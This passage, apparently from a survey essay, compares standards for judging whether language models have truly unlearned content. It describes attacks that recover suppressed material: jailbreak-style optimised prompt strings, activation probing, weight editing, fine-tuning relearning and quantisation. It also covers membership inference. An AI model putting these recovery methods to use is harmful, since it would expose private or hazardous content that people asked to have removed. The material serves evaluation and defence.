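(1 − α)(1 − ε).

With α and ε both at 10%, this is 81%. A guarantee of no more than one failure in 100,000 would require ε to be below one in 100,000. Such accuracy may be possible when the forbidden event is an exact run of words, but it seems much less likely when people would disagree about whether an answer implies a diagnosis.

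### One leak in 100,000 queries

Suppose a developer does achieve a rate of one leak in 100,000 queries. A service that handles 100 million queries a day would then leak about 1,000 times a day. Someone who asks ten questions a day for a year would have a 3.6% chance of seeing a leak. Someone who makes 100,000 independent tries, which software can do automatically, would see at least one with probability

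1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

After 300,000 tries the probability is 95%.

The same published leak rate can also describe different services, depending on which queries the developer counts. Suppose one query in a thousand, or 100,000 a day, is about the forgotten content. If the rate applies to all traffic, and all 1,000 daily leaks occur in answers to these queries, then 1% of these queries produce a leak. If the rate applies only to queries about the content, the service leaks about once a day.

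### Prompts outside the calibration set

The bound is an average over prompts like those in the calibration set. A leak rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every prompt carries the same small risk, or that one prompt in 100,000 leaks every time and the rest never do. Ordinary users face the same average risk in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who finds the leaking prompt can get the content whenever they like and tell other people how. The 63% above is for an attacker who draws prompts at random from normal traffic, which a competent attacker wouldn't do.

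Alkhatib and colleagues give an example of why wording matters. They tested a version of the language model Llama 2 whose developers had trained it to forget the Harry Potter novels. When they described the books' broomstick sport without naming the series, the model answered "Quaffle", the name of a ball used in that sport. It attributed the word to Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels, so what it retained was at least muddled. A developer who had calibrated only with prompts that mention Harry Potter would have missed this answer.

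Feng and colleagues separate the average risk from the worst case. Let Π be a source of prompts, and let R(Π) be the probability that the answer to a prompt from Π contains the forbidden content. Calibration on standard prompts, Π₀, limits R(Π₀). The robust risk is

R_rob = sup R(Π), taken over every Π in a set Q,

where "sup" means, in effect, the largest value. Q contains the standard prompts and also altered versions of them, such as paraphrases. If standard prompts leak once in 100,000 queries but translations into one particular language leak once in 50, then R(Π₀) is 0.001% and R_rob is at least 2%.

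A limit on R_rob would protect much better against a determined prompter, but it would take more work to establish because the developer has to test each kind of alteration separately. It would also cover only the alterations that someone had thought to include in Q.

### A separate guarantee for the weights

Alkhatib and colleagues accept that calibration can fail when people deliberately probe for forgotten content. They propose an output guarantee to cover the deployed system's behaviour and a separate guarantee to prevent anyone from reconstructing training data from the weights. They consider both necessary and complain that researchers have concentrated on the weights and neglected outputs.

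This division makes sense for a company that hosts its own model, because its customers see only the model's answers and it can protect the weights from thieves and employees by other means. But Alkhatib and colleagues define only the output guarantee. An obvious candidate for the other guarantee is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability from a retrained model, but they argue that this should not be the goal of unlearning.

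The division also leaves gaps. A determined prompter never touches the weights, so a guarantee about what people can reconstruct from the weights may not help. The output guarantee doesn't apply either, because this person's prompts aren't like the calibration prompts. When a customer uses a fine-tuning service, the result is a different model, and the leak rate that the developer measured on the original may not hold for it.

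Alkhatib and colleagues point to statistical methods that account for changes in the prompts themselves between calibration and use. Some give more weight to the calibration prompts that resemble the new ones, which requires estimating how much more common each kind of prompt has become. Others loosen the bound according to how far the prompts may have drifted. Both kinds of method could help if, for instance, a developer calibrated a chatbot on office workers' questions and students then started to use it.

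The output guarantee is good evidence about what ordinary users will see, but weak evidence about what someone searching for a leak can find. An attacker can adapt each prompt to the last answer and may arrive at a kind of prompt that never appeared in calibration, which leaves the developer with no data to reweight. Developers can add known jailbreaks to the calibration set, and probably should, but the resulting bound doesn't cover jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

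### Is non-disclosure unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is valuable, and often sufficient if the only aim is to control what users see, but they object to calling it unlearning. In their slides for a July 2026 machine-learning conference, they urge developers who practise output control to call it that and not to claim deletion.

Their objection is partly about the word, but it also concerns derived capabilities, such as the skill gained from the disputed mathematical solutions, which a test on the forget set alone would miss. Alkhatib and colleagues could answer that the developer can choose a broader event, such as solving any new problem of the same kind. But deciding how many new problems the model should fail requires comparing it with a retrained model, which they wanted to avoid.

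Retraining equivalence has the opposite weakness, because it does not help a person whom a retrained model still exposes. Yoon and colleagues concede this. They say that someone who wants the system to stay silent about a subject, even when permitted data covers it, is asking for an output policy, which developers should test as such.

The two groups therefore disagree less about what developers should do than about what to call it. The name matters to the person who made the request. A company could truthfully tell the patient that its assistant reveals her diagnosis in fewer than one in 100,000 answers to ordinary questions, even though her records still influence the model's weights. If the company told her only that the model had "unlearned" her records, she would probably assume that they no longer influenced the weights.

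## View three: the content should resist attempts to recover it

An output guarantee covers people who ask ordinary questions. Under a third view, unlearning succeeds only if someone with a stated level of access and budget seriously tries to recover the content and fails.

### The case for testing by attack

In the poem example, a chatbot that was never trained on the poem and one trained to refuse to recite it may give the same answers to every ordinary request. Only an attempt to recover the poem, such as fine-tuning the chatbots on other people's poems, can show which of them still stores it.

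Many evaluations test a model only with ordinary requests. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, describes the usual assumption behind methods that change the weights, which is that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Deeb and Roger (2024) reject this assumption in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, arguing that such answers show only how readily a model uses its knowledge.

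Their own definition of removal starts from a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and the training data had said so. Training would then have produced slightly different weights. Let Y be the right answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The procedure U has removed the fact if and only if

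I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. If it is zero, someone who studies the unlearned weights with any tool at all can only guess between the two years. A model that has merely learned to refuse the question doesn't meet this condition, because its weights still depend on the answer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a model with billions of weights, so testers have to attack the model and see what comes out. A failed attack is weak evidence, since another might succeed. Deeb and Roger cite RMU, a method that trains a model so that text about the forgotten subject produces scrambled values in its middle layers. RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks, but people then broke it with prompts written by hand.

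### Recovery cost

Recovery cost makes it possible to compare the poet's two chatbots numerically. The tester picks a target, such as 90% of the poem's words in the right order, and a resource, such as fine-tuning examples. Let c_U be the number of examples that bring the unlearned model to the target, and c_N the number that bring a model that never had the content to the same target. By starting from the unlearned model, the attacker saves this share of the work:

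1 − c_U / c_N.

If the unlearned model needs 100 examples and the comparison model needs 10,000, the attacker needs 99% fewer examples, which indicates that the content was hidden in the weights. If the unlearned model needs 9,500, the reduction is 5%, which suggests that the content was removed, as far as this attack can detect.

If an unlearned model recovers content after 100 fine-tuning examples, that result is hard to interpret without knowing how many examples a model that never learned the content would need. If it would need 10,000, the unlearned model probably retained the content, but a four-line poem might take 100 examples to teach to any model. Deeb and Roger criticize earlier studies for counting the fine-tuning steps an unlearned model needed without a reliable baseline for comparison.

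c_U itself matters to someone worried about misuse. If anyone can teach the content to a fresh model with 50 examples, even perfect removal gives little protection. Conversely, a developer might hide content so well that recovering it takes more resources than any likely attacker has. Deeb and Roger accept that this could be enough for safety, and so that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires. They test for removal anyway because developers have tended to overestimate how hard it is to recover hidden content with jailbreaks.

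A high c_U can also be misleading, because some methods deliberately make a model slow to fine-tune, which raises c_U whether or not the content is gone. If the unlearned model needs 20,000 examples where a fresh one needs 10,000, the method has probably made the model slower to learn anything, and an attack that doesn't use fine-tuning might still recover the content easily.

In practice, researchers often fix the budget and measure how much content an attempt recovers. They still need to compare the result with that of the same attempt on a model that never had the content.

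### Attempts through prompts, activations and single weights

Someone with only query access can try to recover unlearned content by rephrasing questions. This can work because unlearning uses a limited set of texts in a limited range of formats, and its effects may not carry over to other texts and formats. Deeb and Roger cite Lynch and colleagues, who recovered information from a model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter, using several methods that included changing the format of the questions.

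In an optimised-input attack, software adjusts a string of tokens until placing it before a few sample questions makes the model answer them correctly. The tester then puts the same string before new questions. If unlearning has only changed how the model processes familiar prompts, an unusual string may bypass that change. Finding the string normally requires access to the model's weights, but someone with only query access could then use it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe an attack of this type by Łucki and colleagues on a model stripped of hazardous knowledge. With a 100-token string optimised on fewer than ten sample questions, the model answered nearly 55% of a multiple-choice test correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

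Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tried the same attack on twelve unlearning methods. Results varied widely even among methods that train a model to refuse, from one that had almost no resistance to one that lost almost none of its effect. Models unlearned with methods related to gradient ascent resisted fairly well, but Fan and colleagues suspect that this is partly because unlearning had damaged the models' ability to generate text.

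Someone who holds the weights can also examine or alter activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for a particular prompt. This can recover the content if the early layers still retrieve it and unlearning only blocks it in later layers. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier used to predict an answer from the activations. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on RMU models that jailbreaks can still defeat, so a probe's failure isn't evidence of removal either.

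An attacker can edit a model's weights directly, without any training. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, did this to image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class of images, such as one person's face. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each class and compares an image's features with every list. After unlearning, images of the forgotten class often still had similar features, and only their link to the label was gone. Ha and colleagues averaged the features of a few such images and used the result to rewrite the label's weights. The classifier then recognised the class about as well as it had originally, while its accuracy on other classes fell by no more than 1%. For some classifiers, a single image was enough. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few images had mostly failed to recover the class from the same classifiers, so a tester who tried only fine-tuning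 would have passed them.

But averaging features is also a standard way to make a classifier recognise a class it has never seen. A classifier retrained without the person's face might also learn to recognise it from a few images. The recovery is evidence of hidden content only to the extent that the retrained classifier does worse.

### Relearning from data that lacks the answer

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model, either with access to its weights or through a fine-tuning service. The attacker has neither the original model nor the full forget set. Hu and colleagues also kept the answers to test questions out of the fine-tuning data, so the model couldn't copy them.

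Hu and colleagues taught a small model 200 questions and answers about ten fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn all 200. For each author, they set one book aside and fine-tuned the unlearned model on material that never mentioned it. In one test, they asked the model what else the writer of "Promise by the Seine" had written. It answered "Le Petit Sultan" before unlearning, "Tensor Law" after unlearning, and "Le Petit Sultan" again after fine-tuning. The model could hardly have guessed that title, since the book doesn't exist.

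This attack recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time when unlearning was light. A similar attack fine-tuned the model on Harry Potter passages that omitted Hermione Granger's name, and the model then produced her name in over 70% of cases. Longer unlearning made recovery harder in both tests. Longer fine-tuning didn't always help the attacker, and the success rate on the invented authors fell after about 40 steps.

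Hu and colleagues then restricted the attacker to public information. They trained a model to memorise 15 passages of 80 words each from a Harry Potter novel, then made it unlearn them. Fine-tuning the model on general facts about the three main characters, with no text from the passages, brought back a good deal of the exact wording, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation.

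They repeated this with hazardous knowledge and general articles on related subjects. GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered the average to 1.67, and fine-tuning raised it again to 5.2. Negative preference optimisation lowered it to 1, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.08. Ren and colleagues classify both methods as attempts at removal because their designers meant to undo the effect of the data, but judging by these figures, the result was much closer to suppression.

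These ratings are less convincing than the book titles. GPT-4 judged how relevant an answer was to the question, not whether it was correct. Gradient ascent can also leave a model producing broken text, so some of the improvement may have come from restoring the model's ability to write sentences.

A simpler experiment helps explain the effect. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise long lists of common first names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared up to seven times. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Then they fine-tuned it on the same lists, each cut off just after "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed. The table shows the share of 100 test prompts on which the model produced the pair again.

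| Fine-tuning steps | Pair appeared once in training | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

According to Hu and colleagues, gradient ascent leaves the association between "Anthony" and "Mark" in place, so fine-tuning that makes "Anthony" likely again also makes "Mark" more likely. Recovery took fewer steps when the two words had appeared together more often in training. A famous poem, which may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, should therefore be easier to recover than a sentence that appeared once.

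The fine-tuning text mattered too. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back on every prompt, compared with 20% for women's names and 9% for gibberish. Hu and colleagues concluded that recovery works best when the text is related to the forgotten material. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that a shared topic plays only a limited role and that shared sentence structure matters more. That would explain why other people's poems could bring back the missing one, if each example pairs a request to recite a poem with its text. The paper suggests breaking up the rigid sentence patterns in the forget set before unlearning, which made relearning harder and unlearning faster in its experiments.

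Fan and colleagues later compared two kinds of fine-tuning across their twelve methods. One used the forget set itself, about 400 examples. The other used some 8,000 examples of unrelated tasks, such as solving school mathematics problems or judging whether a film review is positive. Fine-tuning on the forget set generally recovered more of the forgotten material, but the set contains that material, so scores may have recovered only because the model learned it again.

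Fine-tuning on unrelated data gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't teach the model any biology. In a check on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, negative preference optimisation had reduced the score on questions about hazardous biology to 0.36. The score rose to 0.60 after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and to 0.70 after fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The model unlearned with RMU started at 0.32 and stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 after the same treatment, but reached 0.79 when Fan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the forget set. Testing with only unrelated data would therefore have ranked the two methods differently from testing with only the forget set.

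Hu and colleagues note that a company that hosts its own model can still filter prompts and answers after a customer has fine-tuned it, so relearning alone might not be enough to recover the content.

### Rounding the weights

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Quantising requires the weights, but no data and very little computation, and the person doing it may not intend to recover anything.

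Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested how rounding weights to fewer bits affects unlearned models. They used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model learns a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then has to unlearn them. They tried six methods: gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, each alone and with each of two ways of protecting the model's other abilities. The unprotected versions ruined the model. At full precision, models unlearned with the protected versions retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values for a weight, they retained 83%. Rounding to 8 bits, or 256 values, changed little.

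The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the novels' text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Protection means either further training on retained text or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
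| Gradient ascent, penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation, further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation, penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The retrained model is the control. Rounding didn't raise its score, so rounding alone doesn't make a model better at continuing the novels. The control also provides a fairer measure of how much returned. Zhang and colleagues report that gradient ascent with the penalty recovered to about 89%, which matches its score of 75.6 divided by the original model's 85.3. But a model without the novels would already score 13.6. Subtracting that from both scores gives a recovered share of 62.0 out of 71.7, or 86%, so the correction hardly matters here.

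It matters more for gradient ascent with further training, whose 17.9 is only slightly above the control. However, a test of exact wording alone would not have shown that the same model did much better on questions about the novels after rounding. It scored 33.7, against 24.1 for the retrained model and 36.8 for the original.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by the size of the changes that unlearning makes. Let N be the number of bits and let the largest weight in a group have size w_max. Rounding replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of

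Δ = w_max / 2^(N−1).

In their example w_max is 200, so Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits both values round to 0, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, 3 becomes about 3.1 and 5 becomes about 4.7, so most of the change survives. If unlearning moves every weight this little, the unlearned model rounded at 4 bits is almost the same as the original rounded at 4 bits.

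Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Unlearning in the MUSE benchmark uses steps about 30 times smaller than those in the original training of a comparable model. Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, confined to the parts of the model that respond most to the forget set. With negative preference optimisation and further training, the 4-bit score on the novels fell from 66.0 to 0. The damage to the model's other abilities varied, and the results depended heavily on the settings. In one case, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

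Fan and colleagues confirmed part of this result. On questions about the Harry Potter novels, negative preference optimisation scored 2.1 at full precision and 30.3 at 4 bits. On hazardous knowledge, its accuracy was 28% at every precision, and RMU's was 26% or 27%. Rounding therefore undoes only some unlearning, and a developer has to test each model. Fan and colleagues also found a case where a lower score after rounding did not mean better forgetting. RMU's score on the novels fell from 24.4 to 8.2 at 4 bits, but rounding had damaged the model in general, as its score on material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8.

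### Whether the attempt teaches the content afresh

The main objection to the third view is that an attack may itself add the content it appears to recover from the model. Feng, Xu and colleagues think this happens often enough that many published demonstrations that unlearning failed are inconclusive.

Feng, Xu and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU and tested Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. After fine-tuning on 100 to 500 of the questions, Phi-1.5 did significantly better on the rest. It can't have known anything about the invented authors beforehand, and facts about one shouldn't help with another. The researchers attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the questions. If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, a tester could easily have mistaken the same gain for recovered memory.

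Optimised inputs raise the same problem. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The hazardous biology test in Łucki and colleagues' attack has fewer than 1,300 questions with four options each. Specifying the right option takes 2 bits per question, so specifying it for the 55% of questions that the model got right takes about 1,430 bits. In principle, the string could have contained all of those answers.

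This calculation shows how much a string could hold, but the search may have put far less into it. The software saw fewer than ten of the questions, and it is hard to see how it could have encoded answers to the others. So Feng, Xu and colleagues also trained a copy of a small model on the whole test until it had memorised the answers, then optimised a string on that copy with seven questions. Putting this string in front of the questions raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not memorised the answers, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

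They read this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. The string might instead have helped the original model use what it already knew, or choose better among the letters A to D. Either way, the attack raised the score of a model that had never unlearned anything, so a similar rise in an unlearned model doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

Feng, Xu and colleagues propose two principles. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest that testers agree on a budget for added information and publish how much of it they used. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the different ways people will use the model.

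They support the second principle with results that changed with the answer format. The format matters because an attacker who wants an explanation gets little from a model that can only pick letters. With an optimised string, an unlearned model chose the right letter on 53.9% of the biology questions but gave the right answer in its own words on only 26.3%. Similarly, after fine-tuning, models unlearned with negative preference optimisation returned to their original accuracy when the testers compared the probabilities of the four letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers.

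One of their recommendations is to use the adversarial compression ratio, which addresses the injection problem. A text's ratio is its length divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest prompt that produces a 60-token stanza is 5 tokens long, the ratio is 12, and a prompt that short can't have contained the stanza. Feng, Xu and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio after unlearning as strong evidence of failure. A low ratio is inconclusive, because a model can retain a fact without having memorised any sentence that states it.

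### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed their experiments to avoid re-teaching. They take facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they split the facts at random into T, which the attacker may see, and V, which is hidden from the attacker. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and the testers measure the model's accuracy on V.

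Suppose the unlearned model no longer gives the year of any event. Fine-tuning it on 1969 for the first Moon landing can teach it that year, but not the year the World Health Organization was founded. If the model then gives 1948 for the founding, that date must have already been in the weights. Fine-tuning on T seems to reverse a general tendency not to give dates, so the dates in V come back along with those in T.

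They tested gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The model was mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. T contained 628 facts and V contained 157. To make the test less dependent on format, they unlearned the facts as plain text and used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the measurement. Their recovery rate is

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy on V of the original model after the attack.

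The original model goes through the attack too, so any improvement in test-taking skill should help both models. For facts from the model's original training, including historical dates, general school and university subjects, and hazardous knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that kept the model's general performance within 5% of its starting level. Even when RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce general performance to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after the attack.

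A recovery rate of 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge was hidden, because guessing scores 25% on a four-way choice. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%. Deeb and Roger also chose the fine-tuning settings that gave the best accuracy on V, which slightly favours the attack, but both effects are far too small to explain the result.

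To check that the facts in T don't help with V, they invented random names and years of birth. They took a model that had never seen any of these, fine-tuned it on T, and measured its accuracy on V. The best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing. The third view needs this control, and here the attack taught the model almost nothing about V.

The birthdays also produced the one clear success for unlearning. Deeb and Roger had to fine-tune the model on them before making it unlearn them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never seen them would have a similar recovery rate, so these two methods may have removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short final stage of training are stored superficially and are easier to remove. They tested only one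 dataset of this type. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE make unlearning look more reliable than it is, because they teach a model the content just before unlearning it.

They also tried to defeat their own test. They stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and allowed unlearning to change only the second half, so the birthdays were certainly still in the weights. They required the model to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays so that it couldn't suppress all birthdays. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

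Deeb and Roger acknowledge limits to this design. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on T might not uncover V, and the test would wrongly suggest that the method had removed the facts. The design also can't test the removal of a skill such as programming, because the skill doesn't divide into parts that don't help with one another. The same is true of the mathematical ability that a model gained from another company's worked solutions.

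### What a sound test needs

A tester should first state the attacker's access, the resource to be measured and the level of recovery that counts as failure. Measuring recovery at several amounts of that resource is better than measuring it at one. For example, in the experiment with the two names, the recovery rate was 8% after seven steps and 100% after 17.

The data or prompt used in the attack must not contain the answers, and it shouldn't help anyone work them out. If a tester recovers a patient's diagnosis after supplying a list of her medicines, a doctor could perhaps have inferred it from the list without the model. As the questions about invented authors showed, people can't reliably tell whether data gives an answer away just by reading it.

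The tester therefore needs a never-trained control, a model that never had the content and goes through the same attack. The search for the best settings must also be the same, because an attacker who tries 36 combinations on one model and only one on the other will find a difference between them even if there is none. The original model should also be attacked, to show how high the score could go. If the unlearned model scores near the original and well above the control, it still held the content. If it scores near the control, the tester has found nothing with this attack and should try others.

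The tester should also use more than one format. They should check that the model still works too, because most attempts to recover the content will fail on a model that can no longer write sentences.

The control is hard to obtain for the content that matters most. Researchers can easily find a model that was never trained on an invented author or a random birthday. But they then have to teach that content to the test model by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that content taught this way is easier to remove than what a model learned in its original training. Almost every large model has been trained on well-known novels and bodies of biological knowledge in some form, and training one without them is usually too expensive. Zhang and colleagues' retrained model is a compromise, since it was fine-tuned without the novels but its base model may already have been trained on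 parts of them.

Developers who don't want to rely on a comparison between smaller models can apply Deeb and Roger's division of facts to the large model itself, with the independence of the facts replacing a control. The results on historical dates and hazardous knowledge depend on that independence, because Deeb and Roger had a never-trained model only for the birthdays.

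## View four: each use needs its own standard

A fourth view is that the developer should choose the standard by the use, because the patient, the novelist and the public health agency want different things and face different observers. Retraining equivalence, output guarantees and tests by attack each apply one standard to all three. Shankar and colleagues have developed the fourth view in some detail, specifying an assumed attacker and a minimum level of forgetting for each kind of content.

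### Three levels of forgetting

The lowest level is behavioural suppression, which only has to hold under standard prompts. The next is representation-level attenuation, which reduces the content's influence on the model's internal representations, or activations, though someone may still recover part of it. The highest is true forgetting, which requires the model to be equivalent to one retrained without the content.

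Shankar and colleagues make suppression the standard for copyrighted text. The attacker they have in mind doesn't need the weights, and only queries the model to show that it reproduces a passage. If suppression keeps the passage out of the model's output, the attacker can't show this.

On this view, unlearning personal data requires attenuation. The attacker also knows something about the model, such as its design or that the developer has unlearned something (gray-box access). The attacker can use membership inference to work out what the model remembers and then write prompts to extract it, or can fine-tune the model on a small dataset. A model that has only learned to refuse gives little protection against either attack.

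Removing hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, because the attacker may have the model's weights. Shankar and colleagues rely on results from Łucki and colleagues, who identified the directions in a model's activations that unlearning had affected and cancelled them out. This restored accuracy on a test of hazardous biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing the weights. In the same work, between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights accounted for the whole effect of unlearning, and removing them raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points for every method tested.

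They also require true forgetting for planted triggers, because the attacker who poisoned the training data already knows the phrase that sets off the behaviour. But they found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting, so no developer can currently meet their standard for hazardous knowledge by unlearning.

Each use of unlearning does need its own standard, and one flaw of negative preference optimisation illustrates why. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so when the method makes one wording less likely, others must become more likely. Shankar and colleagues report that these can include close paraphrases of the forgotten text. A paraphrase may be harmless to a novelist who objects only to copying, but paraphrased instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are as useful as the original.

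The individual assignments are weaker. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that suppression fails against someone who searches systematically for prompts, which a novelist's lawyer could do with the right software. Whether text obtained this way should count against the developer is a question for copyright law. They also say that attenuation makes recovery harder for a gray-box attacker without preventing it, but they don't specify how much attenuation is enough. A patient whose diagnosis takes 500 attempts to extract instead of 5 may not feel that the company has met her request.

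### Why true forgetting doesn't guarantee suppression

Shankar and colleagues describe their levels as a "robustness ladder", in which true forgetting defends against every class of attacker. If this were right, a developer who was unsure how people would use a model could aim for the top level and satisfy everyone.

The image generator CommonCanvas is a counterexample. It drew Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no copyrighted pictures of him. Bogen and colleagues treat it as equivalent to a model retrained without those pictures. It meets the definition of true forgetting for those pictures, but it fails the test's lowest level with a two-word prompt.

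The developer could respond by enlarging the forget set, but it is hard to know where to stop. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. If the developer removes every copyrighted picture of him, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes remain. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue might work, but the model would lose much that nobody wanted it to forget. Two developers could therefore both achieve true forgetting of "Spiderman" and end up with very different models.

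This also weakens the argument about hazardous knowledge. Shankar and colleagues reason that true forgetting protects against someone with the weights because the knowledge is no longer there. That follows only if the model had no other way to acquire that knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can remove particular documents before training but can't remove a pattern that runs through many of them, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. A model retrained without a list of dangerous papers might still infer part of their contents from ordinary chemistry.

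Users can also supply the missing content themselves. *UnUnlearning* (2024), by Shumailov and colleagues, bases its argument on in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in a prompt without any change to its weights. Suppose a model has learned a lot of general biology but has never seen anything about a certain pathogen. If a user pastes in a few pages about the pathogen, the model may answer questions as if it had been trained on the subject. *UnUnlearning* concludes that even exact unlearning can't keep a model from using forbidden knowledge, and that developers will still need to filter content.

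How much this matters depends on what the user must supply. Someone who pastes in a whole poem and asks the model to repeat it gains nothing, but someone who pastes in a published abstract and receives a working laboratory procedure gains a lot. Under the third view, neither result would show that unlearning had failed, because the prompt added the information. But the public health agency wants to keep the procedure from reaching the user, whether the decisive fact came from the weights or from the prompt.

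### Forgetting too much

Suppression is not simply a weaker form of forgetting, because pushing it further can make a model overshoot the retrained one, and the overshoot can reveal which items the developer tried to remove.

A common form of membership inference works because training on a text makes it more predictable to the model. Let A be the probability that a text from the forget set is less predictable to the model than a similar text that was never in the training data. For the original model, A is low because the model was trained on the forgotten text. A retrained model was trained on neither text, so A should be near 0.5. If the developer has trained the model aggressively to make the forgotten text improbable, A may be close to 1.

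The benchmark *MUSE* (2024) has a measure of this kind called PrivLeak. With A_U for the unlearned model and A_R for the retrained one, it is in essence

PrivLeak = 100 × (A_U − A_R) / A_R.

A good method should score close to zero, according to the benchmark summary in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024). A large negative score means the forgotten texts still look familiar to the model, and a large positive score means they look less familiar than texts it has never seen.

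An outsider can use either error. If A is 0.95, someone who always picks the less predictable text as the forgotten one will be right 95% of the time. The outsider needs similar texts for comparison and access to the model's probabilities. Having the weights always gives that access, and some hosted services provide it too. Identifying the patient's records as forgotten would reveal that the company once had them and that somebody asked it to delete them.

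*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) shows, using the Harry Potter novels, that a model can forget too much on one test and too little on another. To make the model "forget enough, but no more than necessary", the paper's method sets a target for the model's prediction error on the forget set and stops raising the error once it stays at that level.

| | Exact text reproduced | Questions about the novels | PrivLeak |
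|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | −16.7 |

The retrained model can still continue some passages and answer some questions. The SAUL model does almost none of this, yet it still shows more signs of having been trained on the novels than the retrained model does. Choi and colleagues also tested a method designed to resist relearning. It had a better PrivLeak score, −2.1, but scored only 39.0 on knowledge the model was supposed to keep, against 48.3 for SAUL and 74.5 for the retrained model. A developer might prefer this method if they had to protect the identity of people in the forget set, but would have no reason to if they cared only about copied text.

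### Four models and three tests

An invented example shows how the standards come apart. A poet asks a developer to remove 100 poems, and the developer considers four models:

- a retrained model, which never saw the files of the poems but did see reviews that quote them;
- a refusing model, which the developer trained on everything and then taught to decline requests for the poems;
- an over-suppressed model, in which the developer used unlearning to make the poems extremely improbable;
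- a model filtered before training, for which the developer searched all the data in advance and removed the poems along with every page that quotes them.

The first test measures the share of ordinary requests that return at least eight consecutive words from a poem, and the limit is 1%. The second is membership inference, where PrivLeak must lie between −10 and +10. For the third, the developer fine-tunes each model on other people's poems and repeats the first test. A model passes if its share is no more than 2 percentage points above the retrained model's. All the figures are invented.

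| Model | Ordinary requests | A | PrivLeak | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 4% (fails) | 0.48 | 0 (passes) | 5% (passes) |
| Refusing | 0% (passes) | 0.12 | −75 (fails) | 85% (fails) |
| Over-suppressed | 0% (passes) | 0.96 | +100 (fails) | 6% (passes) |
| Filtered before training | 0% (passes) | 0.50 | +4 (passes) | 1% (passes) |

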